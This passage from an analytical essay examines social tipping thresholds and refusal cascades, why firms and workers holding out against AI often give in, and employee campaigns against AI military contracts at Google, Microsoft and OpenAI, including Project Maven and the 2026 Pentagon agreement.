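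Tipping also failed in an experiment by David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy, published in 2020. Their groups kept a bad norm mainly when members were unsure what the others preferred. This finding and the success of the polls give experimental support for holding an anonymous poll before a refusal. A public counter that stays at three signatures for a week could put people off.

### What the 3.5% figure measures

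Activists often quote a much lower number, 3.5% of a country's population. It comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who used data gathered with Maria Stephan to study campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. None had failed after peak participation reached that level, which in the United States today would be about 12 million people.

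Chenoweth later named two exceptions to the 3.5% rule, a revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011. Both passed 3.5% and failed. The rule rests on few cases because few campaigns have grown that large, and most successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. The figure describes past campaigns, and Chenoweth has cautioned against treating it as a target.

Chenoweth's 3.5% figure is also based on whether governments fell, whereas Centola measured whether the rest of the group joined in. A crowd of 3.5% of a nation usually has far more supporters at home, and it can win by persuading soldiers and officials to stop obeying orders. A company that loses 3.5% of its customers may lose only 3.5% of its revenue, and its remaining customers don't carry out its orders as soldiers and officials carry out a government's. At a firm of 1,000 people, 3.5% is 35 people, and whether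 they can stop a project depends on how hard they are to replace.

### When no small group can start a cascade

Using a percentage also implies that everyone has equal influence. Harris and Topaz avoid this by giving each pair of people its own weight. Their model describes how harmful conduct, such as fraudulent reporting, spreads inside an institution, but the mathematics applies to any behaviour that spreads by peer pressure. The version below applies it to refusal.

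Let *w*(*i*, *j*) be the pressure that engineer *i* feels when colleague *j* refuses, and let *θ*(*i*) be the total pressure that would make *i* refuse. Assume that nobody refuses without some pressure, apart from the few who start. Now add up the *k* largest pressures that colleagues could put on *i*, and call the sum *T*ₖ(*i*). No group of *k* or fewer people can bring in anyone else if, and only if,

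*T*ₖ(*i*) < *θ*(*i*) for every engineer *i*.

Suppose an engineer needs ten units of pressure to join a refusal. The team leader's refusal counts for six, a close friend's for three and any other colleague's for one. Two refusers can exert at most nine units, so it takes at least three to persuade the engineer, and three are enough only if they include both the leader and the friend. If neither of those two refuses, it takes ten other colleagues.

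The condition is hard for a company that wants to prevent refusals to meet, because it has to hold for every employee. Organisers need to find only one person for whom it fails. But the refusal may then gain only one more participant, which Harris and Topaz still count as a cascade.

Harris and Topaz also assume that people never go back once they have started. That is doubtful for refusal, since strikers run out of savings and signers withdraw their names. The guarantee against a cascade still holds if people can quit, because a refuser who gives up only reduces the pressure on everyone else. But a cascade that does start may not last.

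Another of their results concerns firms whose staff must respond to one another to get any work done. Suppose a team can function only if each engineer has four colleagues who can together exert eight units of influence on that engineer. The company best limits the influence of a few refusers by spreading this evenly, at two units each. Three refusers then exert six units. If the most easily persuaded engineer needs five units to join them, the company can protect itself against any two refusers but not against every possible three, however it arranges the team. This holds only if refusal spreads through the same relationships as ordinary work, and it may not, because an engineer can trust a colleague's judgement about code but ignore that colleague's views on weapons.

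Whether a refusal spreads also depends on who talks to whom. One of Harris and Topaz's examples has two groups, which could be a company's safety researchers and its sales staff. If each group influenced only its own members, each refusal would lead to about 1.3 more among the researchers and about 0.6 more among the sales staff. If influence runs equally within and between the groups, the combined figure is 0.95 and a small refusal dies out. If 80% of influence stays within each group, the figure rises to 1.09 and the refusal grows. Growth begins at about 65%. A refusal that would die out in a well-mixed company may therefore spread if the researchers mostly talk to each other.

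### A few firms among a thousand

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulated 1,000 firms deciding whether to adopt a digital technology. Each firm watched a few others. When firms copied only those that were outperforming them, at least half adopted in a rapid takeoff in 99% of runs, even though just 1% had the technology at the start. Adoption reached only about 1% when firms instead copied whatever was common among those they watched.

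A few receptive firms could make a cascade much more likely. Almirall and colleagues first set every firm's threshold at 70% on a network where cascades were possible but uncertain, and only 20% of runs produced one. They then gave 5% of the firms much lower thresholds, raising the others' to keep the average the same, and the share rose to 86%. Granovetter found the same effect when he widened the spread of thresholds. But in some comparisons that matched the overall size of the change, lowering every firm's threshold slightly worked better than lowering a few firms' thresholds a lot.

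The position of the first adopters mattered at least as much. When they were scattered at random on that network, 47% of runs ended in a cascade. Placing them on well-connected firms, or on firms that linked separate communities, raised this to 86–88%, while putting them all in one community cut it to 16%. Each firm in these runs watched only about four others, and one successful example was often enough for it to adopt. This may be why the 16% result seems to contradict the advice to concentrate refusers in a few teams. When firms needed two successful examples, cascades occurred only if firms watched more neighbours and the technology had more initial adopters.

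The model is much less encouraging for firms that refuse AI than for firms that sell it. In most runs, adopters grew on average ten times as fast as other firms, an advantage the researchers chose rather than measured. With a twofold advantage, cascades occurred in only 8% of runs. A firm that refused AI would have to visibly outperform its rivals before others copied it, perhaps by winning customers who distrust the technology. Firms like those in the model would not respond if refusal merely became a little more common.

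### What raises or lowers the number

No single percentage holds across these settings. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) review tipping in systems from magnets to energy markets and warn against applying a result from one system to another without checking its assumptions. One of their cases is the racial segregation of American neighbourhoods, which Schelling modelled. Early researchers found no universal tipping point, and later ones found that each city had its own, linked to racial attitudes that changed over time.

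More pressure does not always help. In the model of *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), the same intervention can tip a population, do little or provoke a backlash. Backlash is a danger when the behaviour requires sacrifice and many people either care only about themselves or hate being worse off than others. Engineers asked to give up their pay while colleagues keep theirs may well react that way.

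For a refusal, these features change the share that is needed:

- Cost. A smaller minority is enough if refusing is cheap or colleagues do not punish it. High penalties can keep a group stuck even when almost everyone wants to change.
- Preference. In the model of Centola and colleagues, less than 10% is enough if people value the new behaviour twice as much as the old one.
- Habit. In the same model, people who remember only their last four meetings tip at a little over 10%, while people who remember 100 tip at about 40%.
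- Commitment. Refusers who will not give in count for more than signers who might.
- Knowledge. Polls lower the number by showing people that others agree with them. A live count of a tiny refusal can raise it.
- Position. Respected colleagues and people with many contacts count for more. If each person needs to see several refusals, the first refusers should be close together.
- Spread of thresholds. A wider spread can lower the number even if the average stays the same.

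## Why people and firms that hold out against AI often give in

A translation agency that avoids AI loses little while its competitors avoid it too. But suppose AI lets an agency charge less, and every client takes the cheapest of three quotes. An agency without AI can then win a job only if neither of the other two agencies uses it. The chance of that is 81% when a tenth of agencies use AI, 25% when half do, and 1% when nine tenths do. By then, the owners may object to AI as strongly as ever, but they would lose nearly all their work by avoiding it.

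The agency is a holdout, meaning a person or organisation that declines to adopt AI while others around it do. A holdout's disadvantage grows as others take up AI. Rivals may become cheaper or faster, shared tools and standards may come to be designed for AI users, or employers and clients may require AI.

Workers who avoid AI can fall behind colleagues who use it, just as firms can fall behind competitors. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted these agents merged about 24% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, than they otherwise would have. They caution that the number of merged changes is not the same as the value those changes deliver. But a manager who ranks engineers by output will notice the gap, and an engineer who avoids the agents may look slow even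 when working as fast as before.

Shared tools and standards can hurt even a holdout who has no rivals. If a hospital shortens its appointments because software now writes the notes, a doctor who still types them will run late every day. Holdouts may also find fewer colleagues interested in trading favours. An experiment in *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) found that using AI for work tasks made people less inclined to ask colleagues for help, although it measured intentions and did not follow people who avoid AI.

 

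A holdout who used to trade favours with those colleagues may find that fewer of them want to continue. However, the experiment measured intentions and did not follow people who avoid AI.

Employers and clients can require people to use AI regardless of how many others use it. A company can do so before any of its staff have tried it. Such a requirement is also the easiest of these pressures to remove, because an employer can withdraw it in an afternoon. Price competition ends only if every competitor stops using AI, and a hospital may need years to rebuild its old timetable.

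### Ten firms that wait for one another

Suppose ten firms are holding out against AI, and each will continue only while enough of the others do. Firm 0 would hold out alone, Firm 1 needs at least one other holdout, Firm 2 needs at least two, and so on up to Firm 9, which needs all nine. While all ten hold out, every firm has as many fellow holdouts as it needs, so none has a reason to adopt AI.

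Then a competitor buys Firm 0 and installs AI there. The other nine firms give in one at a time:

| Firms still holding out | Other holdouts each one sees | Next to give in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 8 | Firm 9, which needs 9 |
| 1 to 8 | 7 | Firm 8, which needs 8 |
| 1 to 7 | 6 | Firm 7, which needs 7 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 | Firm 6, which needs 6 |
| 1 to 5 | 4 | Firm 5, which needs 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 | Firm 4, which needs 4 |
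| 1 to 3 | 2 | Firm 3, which needs 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | Firm 2, which needs 2 |
| 1 | 0 | Firm 1, which needs 1 |

If Firm 9 adopts AI instead, no other firm follows. Each of the nine remaining firms still has eight others holding out with it, which is enough even for Firm 8. If Firm 5 adopts AI, Firms 9, 8, 7 and 6 follow, but Firms 0 to 4 stay out. The group is therefore damaged most by losing the firm that seemed to need no support. Such a firm is unlikely to change its mind, but it can still go bankrupt or get a new owner.

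A group with several unconditional holdouts is sturdier. Suppose five firms have a *k* of 0 and the other five have *k* values of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If one of the unconditional firms adopts AI, nine holdouts remain.

1. Each sees eight others, so the firm that needs nine gives in.
2. Eight remain and each sees seven others, so the firm that needs eight gives in.
3. Seven remain and each sees six others, so the firm that needs seven gives in.
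4. Six remain and each sees five others, so the firm that needs six gives in.
5. Five remain and each sees four others, so the firm that needs five gives in.

The four firms left would each stay out even if no other firm did, so the process stops. In general, the number of firms that stay out is the largest *n* for which at least *n* of the remaining firms have *k* no greater than *n* − 1. The arithmetic is the same as in Granovetter's cascade, except that adoption spreads instead of refusal.

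### What students wanted for quitting social media

People can give in to a product they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this in 2023 among American college students who used TikTok or Instagram. They first asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram.

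The students then imagined that the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to deactivate their accounts for pay. To join them, students wanted an average of $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Finally, each student chose between leaving things as they were and switching off every participant's account, including their own. The average user would instead have paid $24 to switch off TikTok and $6 to switch off Instagram. The researchers told students that they would carry out some of the choices for real money.

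Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Let *u*(1, *X*) be what a person gets from using a free product when a share *X* of others use it, and let *u*(0, *X*) be what the same person gets from abstaining. If a world without the product counts as zero, a user is trapped when

*u*(0, *X*) < *u*(1, *X*) < 0.

On average, using TikTok is worth −$24 to a student, while abstaining when others use it is $55 worse, at −$79. The average student therefore uses TikTok, accepting a loss of $24 to avoid one of $79. These figures are rough because not every TikTok user would have left in the mass deactivation.

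The same procedure showed that students valued navigation apps such as Google Maps even when the choice covered everybody, so they were not simply hostile to technology. The sample is a weaker point, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably liked the apps more. Still, 39% of the Instagram users who declined said they would prefer a world without the app.

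A voluntary pledge may not be enough. Even when other participants were being paid to leave TikTok, the average user wanted $39 to leave too, so many students who would choose a campus without TikTok might log back in once they had one. Part of the $39 presumably reflects friends elsewhere, since students estimated that only about 60% of their mutual friends on Instagram were fellow college students.

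A legal ban can have the same problem. According to a May 2026 research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute, only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 complied with their country's social media ban. Young teenagers would consider it worthwhile to comply only if about two-thirds of them did, so the researchers expected compliance to fall further.

Companies can profit from the trap. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a company can raise demand without improving its product by making life worse for people who don't use it.

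### Parents who would ban AI but pay for it

Some of the same economists ran a comparable study of AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. Parents gave a price for each case if 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use, so it was about $11 higher at 80% than at 20%, an increase of more than 60%.

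All the parents read that AI improves writing and language work while students are using it. Half also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. This warning changed what parents believed about AI's effect on skills but hardly changed what they would pay. It did make them more likely to prefer that no student be allowed to use AI (57%, compared with 44% of the other parents).

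Parents probably pay more because they fear falling behind, rather than because they take other families' use as a sign that AI works well. When the researchers told a further group of parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI, the higher number had no significant effect on how good parents thought the product was or on how many wanted a ban. Among parents who favoured a ban but let their own child use AI, about 20% mentioned fear of falling behind, which was the most common reason given.

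The study is limited as evidence about holdouts because nearly 93% of the teenagers had already used AI, so most parents were deciding whether to buy a better version. Asking the same person for four prices in a row may also encourage them to name a higher price each time. But the result about warnings matters for campaigners because it suggests that publicising a danger may win votes for a restriction without persuading many people to refuse on their own.

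### Careless users and half-hearted doctors

Two theoretical models from 2026 describe people who neither refuse AI outright nor embrace it fully. Hila considers people who already use AI and must decide whether to check its work. Suppose two consultants compete for clients. Each earns 3 if both check and 1 if neither does. If only one checks, that consultant earns 0 and the other earns 5. Each earns more by not checking, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both checked than if neither did. The numbers are illustrative, since Hila specifies only the order of the payoffs, which is that of a prisoner's dilemma.

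A consultant in this game has no *k*, because carelessness pays even if everyone else is careful. Hila adds a reason why it may pay more as it spreads. If *n* people delegate their work to AI without checking it, the value of doing so is

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *P* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* is the gain from working the way others do. Say that quality falls from 10 to 6 as *n* goes from 0 to 100, because errors spread and people lose the skill to catch them. With *C* at 2 and *r* at 0.05, the value to each user still rises from 5 to 8. Hila calls the outcome delegation lock-in: careful users join in because they cannot keep up otherwise, and the work gets worse.

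Hila also describes two ways careful users could survive. A minority may value accuracy or understanding enough to keep checking, or institutions may impose audits and disclosure rules that penalize carelessness. Hila assumes that delegation saves effort immediately while much of the harm arrives later and falls on everyone, but offers no data on how often that is true.

*The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who can reject an AI tool, use it only where it helps them personally, or reorganise their practice around it. The main example is software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. A doctor can use it to finish paperwork sooner, but waiting lists will shorten only if enough doctors change their appointments that the booking system and office staff adapt too.

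Suppose partly using an AI tool saves a doctor 5 units of effort and requires 1, for a net gain of 4. Reorganising work around the tool saves 3 and requires 6, a net loss of 3, but brings a further 10 if enough colleagues also reorganise. Rejecting the tool gains nothing. Doctors copy colleagues who are doing better, so they eventually stop rejecting the tool, and if few reorganise at first, everyone ends up using it partly. A clinic where everyone had reorganised would also be stable, because each doctor would gain 7, but no doctor can bring about that change alone.

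A doctor who rejects the tool gets a payoff of 0 however many colleagues adopt it, so holding out doesn't become worse as adoption spreads. The doctor still gives in, because partial use gives a payoff of 4 from the first day. Outright rejection could last only if the drawbacks of using the tool outweighed its benefits for a doctor, perhaps because a professional body penalised its use.

The refusal to reorganise can last indefinitely without anyone coordinating it. Ercole treats this as a failure, on the assumption that the full change would benefit the health system. Someone who thought an AI-centred clinic was dangerous might welcome the refusal because it keeps deployment narrower, but they could not rely on it forever. In the model, reorganising becomes permanently easier every time adoption passes the necessary level, even briefly, because people forget the old way of working. A failed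 attempt can therefore make the next one easier, unless doctors have meanwhile stopped trusting the hospital to share the gains. Ercole has not fitted any of these quantities to real clinics.

### Pressure from colleagues and employers

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also studied which Microsoft engineers tried GitHub's Copilot CLI, an AI coding agent they were all free to use, between January and April 2026. An engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher when more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used it in the previous two weeks than when none had. A 2% chance of trying it in a given week would thus become about 6%. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it.

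These figures fit the idea that colleagues wear holdouts down, but they do not establish it. Engineers who do similar work may have the same reasons to try a tool, or they may learn from colleagues that it is useful, as the parents apparently did not. Many people also try a tool once, and colleagues' use was less strongly linked to whether engineers kept using the agent, with odds at most 66% higher.

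The source of the pressure is clearer when employers require AI use. Royle (2026), in *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI*, reports that staff at Remote had to complete an AI course or miss expectations in their performance review. In China, Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) describes an internet company in Shenzhen where programmers' quarterly ratings suffer unless AI generates more than 80% of their code. The article attributes many such rules to managers' fear of being left behind, so the pressure on a firm to adopt AI can become a requirement for its staff.

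Requiring workers to use AI is more likely to make them comply than to convince them that it is useful. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many more employees used the assistant for the first time, but their monthly totals clustered at 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work.

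The company later halved the target to 100. The number of queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Sales staff sold 7% more per month. The higher target had evidently led some holdouts to pretend to use AI, which wasted their time and made adoption look higher than it was.

Secret refusal of this kind protects individuals, but it is a poor start for coordinated refusal because colleagues see only the rising totals. An employee quoted by Huxiu went further and deliberately left the AI's mistakes uncorrected, for fear of losing the job once the AI learned to do it.

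Employers can also lose enthusiasm for AI for reasons that have little to do with anyone's objections. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) attributed a change in companies' incentives to the cost of the tools. Some managers have also come to distrust the results. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments in which supervisors had a 68% chance of trusting an employee's report if the employee had not used AI, and a 24% chance if they had. The chief executive of one recruiting company banned AI-written messages between staff after receiving too many of them.

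### Communities that ban AI-made work

Some communities require contributors to avoid AI in the work they submit. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a free program that lets one computer imitate another, adopted a similar rule in 2025 because contributors could not vouch for the legal origin of AI-written code. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* refuses machine-written stories, and the music shop Bandcamp announced in January 2026 that it would ban music made wholly or substantially by AI.

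A shared rule removes some of the pressure that makes individual holdouts give in. *Clarkesworld* bans AI-generated stories, so writers who submit there do not have to compete with people who generate a story in a minute, as long as the editors can enforce the ban. Volunteers on a software project have no employer on the project to set quotas, and the project will not go bankrupt if a rival adds features faster, though it may lose users.

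The spread of AI can even give people who review submissions more reason to ban it. The magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to new stories in February 2023 after receiving hundreds of machine-written ones in a month. AI let people produce stories with much less effort, but reading them took editors as much work as before. Maintainers of free software have the same problem when strangers send them code.

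In art markets, buyers who want human work also support holdouts. Suppose 100 illustration studios share 1,000 customers, ten each, and 100 of those customers will buy only from studios that do not use AI. The other 900 switch to AI-made pictures as soon as they can. When half the studios have adopted AI, the 50 holdouts have just two customers each and are under great pressure to follow. But if only ten holdouts remain, they have ten customers each, as many as at the start. Beyond a certain point, each studio that adopts AI leaves more customers for the remaining holdouts.

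In a market like this, 10 of the 100 studios can hold out for a long time while the other 90 use AI. Those 90 also have a reason to lie about using it, because some customers pay extra for human work. These customers need some way to recognise human work, and so do the volunteers at Gentoo, who may be unable to tell whether a contributor wrote the code themselves.

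## When employees' refusals change what AI companies do

An illustration studio that refuses to use AI can survive by selling to customers who want human work, but engineers who refuse to build an AI system for their employer need the employer to give way. Their leverage is the damage their refusal would do to the company, which is greater when they are hard to replace and when many of them act together. Management weighs that damage against what it would lose by conceding.

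Suppose *n* engineers threaten to leave over a contract. Management puts the chance that they mean it at *q*, and each departure would cost the company *c* in hiring and lost time. Managers who care only about money will concede when

*q* × *n* × *c* > *V*,

where *V* is what they would lose by conceding. If *V* is $5 million, a departure costs $500,000 and the threat is as likely as not to be genuine, 21 engineers are enough. If *V* is $1 billion, because the customer would take other business away too, it takes more than 4,000 such engineers, or 41 people whose departures would cost $50 million each.

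Managers can use the number of signatures on a petition to estimate roughly how many employees might leave. The formula leaves out bad publicity, which makes it harder for managers to refuse employees' demands. Employees seldom generate bad publicity without journalists.

### Project Maven in 2018

Google agreed in 2017 to supply image-recognition software for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. Most of its staff learned of the contract in early 2018, and Gizmodo made it public that March. By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. By mid-May the letter had about 4,000 signatures, and about a dozen employees had resigned.

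Google defended the work at first, saying that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. Google kept working on Maven until then.

The employees had a good deal of leverage. The 4,000 who signed made up about one in 20 of the parent company's roughly 85,000 employees, and rival firms were eager to hire AI researchers. Conceding was also cheap, since the contract was initially worth roughly $9 million, although leaked emails showed that some managers expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

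Journalists also put pressure on Google. On 30 May the New York Times published internal emails in which Fei-Fei Li, then a chief scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that any mention of weaponised AI would be "red meat to the media". Google gave up the contract two days later. But reporters had a story largely because employees objected and leaked documents, so the effects of press coverage and employee protest can't be cleanly separated. Greene reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company, and she probably meant both the coverage and the protest.

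A week after Greene's announcement, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons mainly intended to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms, though Pichai said the company would keep working with the armed forces in other areas. That October, Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the necessary security certifications.

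The promise that employees won in 2018 lasted less than seven years, and management had always been free to withdraw it. On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles that dropped the bans on weapons and surveillance. The post argued that democracies should lead the development of AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. Hassabis later insisted that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

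### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft employees in the group No Azure for Apartheid began campaigning in 2024 against the company's sales to the Israeli military. In May 2025, Microsoft responded that its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its cloud and AI products to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a second review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services.

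The press deserves much of the credit. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have found itself because it had promised not to look at customers' data. More than a year of protest had led only to a review that cleared the company. But the reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the firm, and the protests had made the subject harder for executives to ignore.

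Microsoft gave up little by conceding, which also helped the campaign. Its standard terms already forbade the mass surveillance of civilians, so Smith could enforce an existing rule against one unit and keep the company's other Israeli contracts. The campaign narrowed a deployment but fell far short of its demand that Microsoft stop supplying the Israeli military.

The protesters faced harsher consequences than their colleagues did. Microsoft dismissed an employee who had interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025, another who had interrupted a conference in May, and four more after protests in August that included a sit-in at Smith's office. It accused them of breaking company rules and disrupting work, and did not rehire them when it cut off the unit.

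### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, without separate bans on autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their leaders to refuse too. They argued that the Pentagon was exploiting each company's fear that the others would give in. By 27 February more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

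In April Google employees sent Pichai another letter, asking him to turn down classified military work. On 27 April news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Google had not told its staff, and Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, learned of it from a group chat.

The contract mentions the employees' two main worries. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under its terms, Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Fortune that the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google must remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from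 doing something lawful.

Counts of the April letter's signatures differ, partly because people kept signing. Nolan gives close to 600 when the likely deal leaked and about 1,000 by 4 May, but the higher figure came from one anonymous DeepMind researcher. The next day, Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, still gave "more than 600". For comparison, ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) describes union leaders delivering that petition, on an unrelated subject, to Pichai on 16 July.

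| Date of count | What employees signed | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2018 | Letter against Project Maven | More than 3,000 |
| Mid-May 2018 | The same letter | About 4,000 |
| 27 February 2026 | *We Will Not Be Divided* | More than 300 at Google, more than 60 at OpenAI |
| Late April 2026 | Letter to Pichai against classified work | About 600 |
| 4 May 2026 | The same letter | About 1,000, by one researcher's estimate |
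| 16 July 2026 | Petition for layoff protections | 4,500 |

Google's parent company had more than doubled in size since 2018, so even 1,000 signatures would represent fewer than one in 180 employees. Some staff never heard of the letter. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Fortune that Google closed many mailing lists and its internal social network after that dispute, which made organising harder. Organisers of the layoffs petition still reached thousands of people in 2026, but they had a union's support and an issue that affected every signer's own job. Some employees may also have been too cautious to sign the April letter. In 2024 Google had dismissed 28 employees, or about 50 by the protesters' count, after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel.

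Many of the signers had also become easier to replace. Fortune's interviewees attributed this to layoffs, cost-cutting and managers' hope that AI would do engineers' work. *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that since June Google had been offering staff in five countries packages to leave. A company that is paying employees to leave has little reason to fear an ordinary employee's threat to quit.

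Google risked far more by conceding to its employees than it had in 2018. The government had responded to Anthropic's refusal by naming the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering defence contractors to stop using its products, and Google had reason to fear similar treatment. It could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. In a memo to staff, Google wrote that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to. Hassabis argued that Google needed to work with governments so that democratic values would prevail.

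OpenAI's managers conceded more. The company's agreement led to dissent among staff, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott. Sam Altman then apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought the published parts of OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee than Google's against some kinds of domestic surveillance. Employees and customers were pressing OpenAI at the same time, so it is hard to know how much the employees achieved.

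### Alex Turner's plan

Turner expected the usual methods to fail. Google had already ignored a large petition. He guessed that it would not care much if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but that it would care if a few celebrated ones did. In the formula, he wanted a very large *c* to make up for a very small *n*.

Turner settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, so Turner reasoned that Dean had in effect already agreed to leave if Google supplied them.

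On 26 February Turner posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel urging the industry to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart, and Turner noted who they were and approached them privately. Within about two days, roughly 250 people had signed a petition asking Dean to act.

On 9 March Dean publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon by signing an amicus brief, a submission to a court by people outside a case. Only 18 DeepMind employees signed it, but the New York Times reported on 18 March that the brief had added to some officials' reluctance to rely on Google, which they remembered for dropping Maven. That refusal, eight years earlier, was still making Google a less attractive supplier. It may even have delayed the agreement, though nobody has published a timetable that would show by how much.

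When Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March, several senior employees had already signalled that they would take a stand if Dean did, so each had a threshold of one specific person. Turner had not built the plan around a larger group because he thought management could break one up by offering its most senior members retention bonuses of, say, $15 million, leaving the rest unsure who was still committed. Ten such bonuses would cost $150 million, which would be worth paying if conceding would cost $1 billion. A plan that depends on one person avoids this problem but fails if that person declines.

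Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal that gave Google something specific to concede. Under it, the chief scientist would appoint a seven-seat body to review military contracts, with two seats held by the cloud business. The body could delay a deal by at most ten days. Management could overrule the body but would have to disclose having done so in a yearly report to AI staff. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff. Turner says that junior staff gave it a first review and that the senior staff never replied.

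Turner believes that Dean never threatened to leave, because the contract has no binding limits and he thinks a threat would have secured at least one. This inference is weak, since the Pentagon was demanding the same broad permission from every supplier, and Turner himself accepts that it would have rejected his proposal. A threat from Dean could have worked only if Google had been willing to give up the contract, and outsiders might never have heard of a threat that failed.

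By 5 August Dean had left Google, although Pichai had tried to keep him. Turner welcomed the departure as honouring the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon agreement. There were other reasons to leave that summer. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) connects the chief executive's departure with low morale, a loss of talent and delayed models. Whatever Dean's reason, he left more than three months after the signing, too late to influence it.

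### The resignations

Turner left on 9 June without another job. He knew of one other person who had quit over the agreement, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android. In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, became at least the third person to quit over it. About a dozen people had resigned over Maven.

Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently. Biddle reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) that Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the agreement, and resigned six months later over the company's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

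Liguori's resignation does seem to have had some effect. She published DeepMind's employment agreement for researchers, which barred them for life from making negative comments about the company. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that DeepMind was looking to amend the clause in existing contracts as a result. The amendment wouldn't change the Pentagon agreement, but it would let former employees warn the public about the next one. Google would also lose almost nothing by making this change, whereas it might lose a great deal by breaking with the Pentagon.

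### The union drive in London

DeepMind's London staff had begun looking for a more lasting form of pressure. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would let the union negotiate for the whole office of about 1,000 people. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", since only union members had taken part. Without knowing how many members there were, we can't judge support across the whole office from the 98%.

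The workers wanted Google to stop supplying the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right of each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds. Nolan reports that the campaign's plans included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

Some of this organising predated the Pentagon agreement. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) lists an application by two unions, the CWU and Unite, concerning Google's British company, published the previous November. The committee is the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union.

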